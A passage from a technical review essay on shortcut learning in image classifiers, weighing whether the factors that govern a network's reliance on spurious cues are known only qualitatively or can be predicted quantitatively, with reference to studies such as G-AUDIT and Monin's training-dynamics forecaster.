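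- **Forgetting** is how much error remains when the early blocks have learned from the shortcut data but the later ones learn from clean images.

They extended the group of early blocks one block at a time and recorded how much each addition raised the two effects, encoding of the shortcut and forgetting of the core feature, as a share of the total damage. In ResNet-18 with the strong watermark, encoding rose mostly in the third and fourth blocks (26.1% and 45.6%), while 76.1% of the rise in forgetting came with the last block. All four networks encoded the shortcut in earlier blocks and lost the core feature mainly at the end.

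No single block of ResNet-18 was responsible for the damage. When the researchers tested the blocks separately, the encoding effects added up to 144% of the damage and the forgetting effects to only 11%. The blocks interact, so their separate effects can't be treated as shares of the total. Le and colleagues found something similar in the last layer before the decision, where switching off the units that responded most to the coloured patches in skin photographs raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%.

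Tsoy and Konstantinov also calculated how much of the variation in these patterns each experimental factor explains. In their introduction, they report that dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% of the variance for encoding, and that shortcut frequency and optimiser explain 62.3% for forgetting. In their results section, these figures are 83.8% and 57.0%.

The variance is in how the rise in encoding or forgetting is spread over the six blocks, not in how much a network relies on the shortcut. The researchers first divided each effect by the total damage, so a network that lost a lot of accuracy and one that lost little could have identical patterns. The frequency of the shortcut explained only 0.4% of the variance in encoding, even though raising it nearly tripled the damage from the strong watermark in ResNet-18.

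The researchers changed the learning rate or weight decay in one or two blocks at a time and used the patterns to help predict how much this would reduce the damage. A regression that included the location measures explained 36% of the variation when they raised the learning rate and 54% when they lowered it, but only 5% to 7% when they changed weight decay. The best location also varied between datasets and architectures, so they recommend deciding for each case which layers to adjust.

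## Whether the governing factors are known only qualitatively

Tsoy and Konstantinov's advice to choose the layers case by case is reasonable when nobody has a general rule. Researchers know the direction of many effects. For instance, networks usually rely more on a shortcut that covers more of the image. Researchers have often measured the size of an effect in their own experiments too, but it is much less clear whether those measurements could predict its size in a different experiment.

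### What a quantitative account would be

A quantitative account would use measured properties of the cue, the data, the architecture and the training to predict how much a network will rely on the cue. Its predictions would have to hold, within a stated error, for cases not used to fit it.

Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50, at a given learning rate, on photographs in which the background matches the label 95% of the time and fills two thirds of the picture. The rule might predict that the network will follow the background on 40% of conflict images, give or take 5 points. The developer could then train the network to test the prediction.

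The measurements have to come before training, because a measure of availability taken from the network's reliance on a feature can't also explain that reliance. The cases have to be new, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of past results. The rule also has to state its error, because otherwise no result could count against it.

The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues offers a list instead of a rule. It names four sources of inductive bias, the assumptions that make some solutions easier for a network to learn than others:

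- **Architecture.** Convolutions make it harder for a network to use an object's location.
- **Training data.** Most datasets contain shortcuts, and adding more data rarely removes them, though altering the data can block a particular one.
- **Loss function.** Cross-entropy lets a network stop at a simple predictor, while a modified loss can force it to use all the available information.
- **Optimisation.** Gradient descent favours simple functions. Large learning rates favour simple patterns shared by many examples, and small ones favour complex patterns and memorisation.

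This list is qualitative. A developer could use it to decide where to look for trouble, but not to work out how much reliance on a shortcut would fall if the learning rate doubled, or what would happen if two sources had opposite effects. Geirhos and colleagues call the interactions between training method and architecture "poorly understood so far" and think strong claims are possible only in simple cases.

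### The case that knowledge is mostly qualitative

Several researchers have said that the field lacks a general theory. Hermann and colleagues write that "we lack a general understanding" of why networks prefer some features over others that predict the label equally well or better. Wolff and Wolff say that feature preference is "still not understood at a fundamental level". Park and colleagues call their main result a "qualitative pattern" that recurs across tasks. The more specific argument below has six premises, some of which appear in the literature, while others are inferences from how researchers designed their studies.

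Researchers usually choose the cues by hand. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, point out that it took manual inspection to find well-known shortcuts such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), recommends a test that needs a label for every candidate cue, so the test leaves out any cue that nobody thought of. The published cases therefore seem to be a biased sample. Researchers plant cues they expect networks to use and write up the natural ones that caused failures, so the literature can't show how often networks ignore a cue they could have used.

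Judging from their designs, most studies also vary one factor at a time, and Geirhos and colleagues call for research that separates the four sources and explains how they interact. Interactions can be large, as when a watermark's frequency and visibility reinforced each other in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments. They can also come from a setting that few people would think to report, such as how often the shortcut appears in each class of the validation images, which determine when training stops. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) looked for signs of a shortcut in the confidence of a network's middle layers. When the shortcut was equally common in both classes of the validation images, the signs were much weaker in DenseNet-121 than in ResNet-18. When the validation images kept the same correlation as the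 training images, the signs became pronounced in DenseNet-121 as well.

The paper suggests that DenseNet-121's larger capacity helped protect it in the balanced case. But capacity has no agreed measure either. DenseNet-121 has many more layers than ResNet-18 but fewer parameters, about 8 million compared with 12 million.

A third difficulty is that studies use "reliance" to mean different things. Some researchers count answers on conflict images, some measure accuracy after removing a cue, and others test whether a simple classifier can read the cue from inside the network. A network can represent a cue without relying on it, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that a cue may also affect the answer before it becomes easy to read. The dispute over texture showed that two measures can give very different results for the same network.

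Accuracy on new data does not reliably show how much a model relies on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) ranked question-answering language models by their accuracy on other datasets and by how much they relied on known shortcuts. In some cases the two rankings were largely independent. This evidence comes from language models, but the same reasoning applies to any out-of-distribution test, including those for image networks, because the new data may contain the old shortcut or be difficult for an unrelated reason.

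Researchers have no common unit for the strength of a cue. Hermann and colleagues object that the measure used in the work on gradient starvation mixes up predictivity and availability. Other groups have measured a cue's strength by the pixels it covers, its amplification, the parameters a network needs to learn it, or its alignment with the leading eigenfunctions of a kernel. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) used the number of passes through the data a network needs to learn the cue. Nobody has published a way to convert between most of these measures.

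The proofs concern simpler networks, as noted in the papers. Hermann and colleagues used only two layers to make the mathematics tractable. For simplicity, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* allows only one core feature and one shortcut.

The last premise, that researchers rarely test a prediction on new cases, is also an inference. Most of the studies only fit a line or report a trend.

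### A formula for feature preference

Some groups, however, have begun to make quantitative predictions. Wolff and Wolff came close to a general rule in 2022. They used ten simple features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features in the same picture, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. They trained ResNet-18 on five such classes at a time, then tested it on new pairs whose two features came from different classes. A feature's preference score was how often the network chose that feature's class when the feature was present.

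The score rose in a straight line with the number of pixels in the feature. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed, and with sizes matched they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. The score fell in a straight line as they varied a circle's hue more from image to image, or made a blue circle more like the green one. It also fell when the feature was missing from more of its class's training images. They proposed that

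$$\text{preference} = \text{signal (pixel count)} - \text{noise (deviation + overlap + predictivity)}.$$

This is a sketch of a rule and can't yet produce a number. It has no coefficients to put its terms on a common scale, and without them nobody can subtract a change in hue from a count of pixels. Predictivity also has the wrong sign, since preference for a feature increases with its predictivity. The researchers presumably meant a lack of predictivity.

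They did test the idea on a network and images that others had made. In the cue-conflict images of cats with elephant skin, texture covers the whole picture, so the formula implies that removing some of it should increase shape bias. An ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape-bias score of 21.4% on the original images, 66.3% when the texture outside the object was masked, and 87.7% when the masked objects were also shrunk to half their width and height. Shrinking should help because it halves the length of an object's outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured surface. The formula correctly predicted the direction of both changes, but it could not have predicted the scores themselves.

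The finding that cue types are equal conflicts with the results of Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks strongly preferred colour to shape and orientation. Pixel counts might explain the difference, because in Scimeca and colleagues' pictures a change of colour alters every pixel of the object, while a small rotation alters only those near its edge. But the formula includes no rule for counting the pixels of an orientation, so anyone applying it this way would have to choose one.

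The complexity of the network itself may also matter. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured the complexity of untrained networks' outputs by how well a standard method could compress them. Changing a scaling factor for the activation functions raised or lowered this complexity. On a task with coloured digits, networks that started out simple learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest for networks of medium complexity and fell beyond that. A developer could measure this complexity in advance, as the criterion requires, but the published result is a correlation on one kind of task, with no estimate of the error on new ones.

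### Treating easy solutions as suspect

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution. Evolution took millions of years to produce animals that recognise objects, and engineers worked on the problem for decades. If a tiny network can recognise objects, it has probably found a shortcut.

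They first used this as a warning sign, by comparing a very small network with a large one on the same data. For digits the small network was a single layer that adds up weighted pixels, and for photographs it had one convolutional layer with four filters and a classification layer. The photographs came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and in one version each class had its own artistic style as a shortcut. Each row gives accuracy on test images of the same kind as the training images:

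| Training images | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Digits with a colour for each class | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Photographs with a style for each class | 70.1% | 88.0% |

A small network's high score is a clear warning of a shortcut on photographs, but a much weaker one on digits. A network this small should not be able to name 70% of pictures from 200 classes, and both networks trained on the styled pictures did little or no better than guessing on ordinary ones. On digits, the small network scored 97% with the shortcut, but ordinary digits are so easy that it scored 91% without one. Someone who had only the coloured digits could not have told from the 97% that the network was using a shortcut, and the researchers give no threshold above which a score should raise suspicion.

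Their other method reduces reliance on the shortcut. The small network learns first, and each training image $i$ then gets a weight

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. The large network trains on the same images, with each image's loss multiplied by its weight and the weights in a batch scaled to add up to 1. An image that the small network classifies with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02 before scaling. One that it gets right with only 55% confidence gets 0.45, so it counts more than 22 times as much.

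Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, with ResNet-56 and VGG-11 as the large networks. They planted a shortcut in 30% of the training images, either a line of three red or blue pixels in the corner or a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. A simple classifier given only the small network's weights for the images could tell which ones contained the coloured line 91.5% of the time. With weights from a large network, its accuracy fell to 70.0%. Always answering "no shortcut" would have been equally accurate, so the large network's weights were useless for this purpose.

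After ordinary training, the large network was accurate when the shortcut was helpful but did poorly when it was misleading. After weighted training, it did about equally well whether the shortcut was helpful, missing or misleading.

The method has the advantage that its users don't need to know what the shortcut is, but it depends on choosing a small network that can learn the shortcut and little else. The benefit was smaller for pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, probably because the small network had also learned something about the objects. The researchers say that no simple procedure guarantees a good choice of network. The underlying assumption can also fail when texture is the core feature, because a small network might then solve the task properly, and the method would discount the best training images.

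All the shortcuts in these tests were artificial, so the 91.5% is a good score for spotting planted images in one dataset. It doesn't predict how much a network would rely on these shortcuts, and it gives no estimate for naturally occurring ones.

### Scoring attributes before training

Drenkow and colleagues describe G-AUDIT, a method for ranking possible shortcuts in a medical dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it (a version of the paper appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026). The method gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year the image was taken.

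Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. If $A$ is the attribute, $Y$ the diagnosis and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A),$$

rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 means that the attribute settles the diagnosis. Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The researchers train a ResNet-18 to predict the attribute, then compute how much information its predictions carry about the true value.

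When the disease affects how the image looks, they compute detectability separately for patients with each diagnosis. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) show why this is necessary in *Data AUDIT*, which describes an earlier version of the method. They invented an attribute that had no effect on the images but often went with malignant moles. A network could "detect" it far better than chance by recognising malignant moles. Within each diagnosis, the network's predictions contained no information about the attribute.

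Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of telling malignant from benign spots:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

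The year and the image's original dimensions ranked as the main risks, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The network could recover the dimensions even though every image was resized and cropped to the same shape. An expert still has to judge the result, because a high-scoring attribute may be medically relevant. Pavlak and colleagues left age out of their ranking for this reason.

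The scores are hard to interpret by themselves, and Drenkow and colleagues say that their magnitudes "are not easily comparable across datasets". To calibrate the scores, they put an artificial mark in the images, varied its utility, trained a diagnostic model at each level, and tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the model's AUC was about 0.2 lower on these images.

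This is a large loss for such a small utility. With two equally common diagnoses and an attribute that has two values, a utility of 0.05 means the attribute matches the diagnosis about 63% of the time. The test is deliberately extreme, though, because the relationship would not reverse completely in any real clinic. The researchers call the result an approximate upper bound, but that holds only if no real attribute is easier for a network to use than the artificial mark, which they did not establish.

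Pavlak and colleagues came closer to testing the scores as predictions. They added artefacts such as noise and JPEG compression to another set of skin images, in 36 combinations of artefact and utility, and measured how far each combination lowered a model's AUC when the artefact became misleading. The method classed 32 of the 36 as visible. The other four used very light compression, which did not measurably harm the models.

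Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones usually did more damage. The researchers compared the rankings by detectability and by damage using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 across five levels of utility. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings put 90% of pairs in the same order.

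This is good evidence that the scores can rank planted artefacts. But measured detectability fell as utility rose, so the two scores are not independent. Both skin studies used Swin transformers for diagnosis and convolutional networks only to predict the attributes. Neither study checked whether models relied most on the natural attributes with the highest scores. Drenkow and colleagues did show that the year was easy to read from a trained diagnostic model, but they note that this doesn't necessarily mean the dataset is biased.

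G-AUDIT was also tested on medical notes and on tables of intensive-care data. On the tables, an attribute's detectability agreed well with how easily it could be read from a trained model, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the type of model used to detect the attribute. The method therefore produces sensible rankings on very different kinds of data.

### Forecasting failure during training

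*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) is the only one of these approaches that predicts something about a network before it happens. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel in the top left corner that always matched the label. Monin trained a very small convolutional network many times from different random starting points. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while, then diverged as the network began to depend on the pixel.

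Monin counted a run as having failed once the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points and stayed apart for at least 81 of the next 90 training steps. The aim was to predict this from the training data alone, without looking at any image that lacked the pixel. At each step the program recorded nine quantities:

- the loss and the accuracy on the current batch
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights
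- how far the weights had moved since the previous step and since the start
- the network's average confidence, and its confidence when it was right
- the entropy of its predictions, which is high when it spreads its probability evenly

The forecaster summarised each quantity over the last 100 steps by its current value, mean, spread and slope. A logistic regression combined these 36 numbers into a probability that the failure would begin within the next 200 steps. Monin fitted it to some runs and tested it on others. Half the moments were shortly before a failure and half were well before one, so guessing would be right half the time. Monin then applied the same forecaster, without refitting, to a small fully connected network.

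| Information the forecaster used | New runs of the convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Means of the nine quantities only | 71% | 61% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
| Training step only | 50% | 50% |

Two further batches of convolutional runs gave 72% and 71% with all nine quantities, so the first result was not peculiar to one batch. The training step alone was useless for forecasting, so the forecasts don't rely on failures tending to occur at a certain stage. When the forecaster used only the current value of each quantity, without its history, it raised an alarm at 75% to 82% of the moments in runs that never failed, compared with about 3% when it used all four summaries.

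Even at 3%, a run of 12,000 steps would have about 350 flagged moments, so an alarm that went off at the first one might often be false. Monin treats designing a usable alarm as a separate problem.

The change of architecture is the most informative part of the study, because few other studies test a fitted rule outside the setting that produced it. Forecasts based on weights and gradients were worse than guessing on the new network, probably because the typical sizes of weights and gradients depend on the architecture. Forecasts based on confidence and entropy, which mean the same thing in any classifier, were almost as good as before. However, every fully connected run failed, so the test can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for that design.

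The forecaster predicts when a gap will open but not how wide it will get. Monin also excluded runs that failed very early, which would be the hardest to catch in time. Every run used the same perfectly predictive pixel as the cue, and Monin makes no claim about imperfect shortcuts or larger networks.

### The factors side by side

The table collects the main factors. "Size measured" means that a study reported how much the effect changed in its own units.

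| Factor | Effect on reliance | Size measured? | Replicated? | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More predictive shortcut | Rises, steeply near 100% | Yes | Yes, by several groups | Wolff and Wolff found a straight line |
| Shortcut covers more of the image | Rises | Yes | Yes, by two groups | A single planted pixel can also dominate |
| Stronger or more visible shortcut | Rises | Yes | Yes, in number lists and photographs | None in these studies |
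| Shortcut varies more between images | Falls | Yes, for hue | One study | None in these studies |
| Simpler shortcut | Usually rises | Mostly as rankings | Yes, but "simple" varies in meaning | No preference between cue types at equal pixel counts |
| Deeper network | Rises in fully connected networks | Yes | One study | Larger pretrained networks gave mixed results |
| Transformer instead of convolutions | Unclear | Yes | No | The ranking reversed with more pretraining |
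| More pretraining | Usually falls | Yes | Partly | Training on a perfect shortcut can undo it |
| Higher learning rate | Falls if there are exceptions | Yes | On several datasets, by one group | Rose with a perfect shortcut |
| More weight decay | Varies | Yes | No | Direction differed between networks |
| Unreliable shortcut early in training | Falls | Yes | On several tasks, by one group | The benefit disappeared with later training |
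| Penalty on confident outputs | Should fall | Not on a shared scale | Two groups proposed it | The shortcut can survive it, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* |

Researchers know more than the direction of these effects, since nearly every row of the table includes a measured size. The properties of the cue have much more consistent effects than those of the network and its training. In the lower half of the table, even the direction of an effect often depends on a factor in another row, such as whether the training data contain exceptions.

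The results in the first row may disagree because the studies use "predictive" differently. Wolff and Wolff made a feature less predictive by leaving it out of some images, so it never pointed to the wrong class. In the border and texture experiments, a less predictive cue did point to the wrong class in some images, and those exceptions led the network to rely more on the core feature.

### How much of the argument survives

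The complaint that researchers pick the cues by hand is weaker than it was. G-AUDIT ranked the year of a photograph above age and sex without anyone suspecting it first, and Dagaev and colleagues' small network can flag suspicious images without naming any cue. Neither method removes the problem, because G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes, and someone still has to work out what the suspicious images have in common.

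Some studies now vary more than one factor at a time. Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability together, Tsoy and Konstantinov combined several factors in one design, and Pavlak and colleagues crossed artefacts with levels of utility. Few experiments vary a property of the cue together with the architecture and the training settings, and most of the conflicts in the table involve that combination.

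The objection about measures of reliance still fully applies. Dagaev and colleagues report accuracy with a misleading cue, Pavlak and colleagues report a fall in AUC, and Monin reports the moment when removing the cue starts to lower performance by more than 5 points. A good result on one of these measures implies little about the others.

The lack of a common unit is now mainly a problem for availability. Information works reasonably well as a unit for predictivity, and both Park and colleagues and G-AUDIT use it. Detectability doesn't work as a unit for availability because it reaches its maximum too early. When Pavlak and colleagues added noise to images, detectability was 0.997 for faint noise and 1.0 for noise ten times as strong. A network can find either when that is its task, but when more than one cue is available, visibility strongly affects which one it uses, as the watermark experiments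 showed. Detectability can't predict this effect because it gives faint and obvious cues nearly the same score.

All of the replies are experimental, so none of them affects the premise about proofs. The weight-decay theory made a numerical prediction about image networks, but the prediction failed on the photographs with borders.

The premise that researchers rarely test predictions on new cases also holds. Monin's study is a partial exception, but its new cases were only fresh runs with the same pixel and one other small network. Even within their own studies, Tsoy and Konstantinov's regression predicted almost nothing about weight decay, and Park and colleagues' trend line did not capture the steep drop at a perfect shortcut.

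A proper test could use existing methods. Pavlak and colleagues already have the utility, the detectability and the resulting fall in AUC for 36 combinations. Someone could fit a formula to the data for most of the artefacts, predict the fall for the rest, and report the error in AUC points. Repeating this with convolutional networks and a second dataset would show whether the formula holds beyond the images used to fit it.
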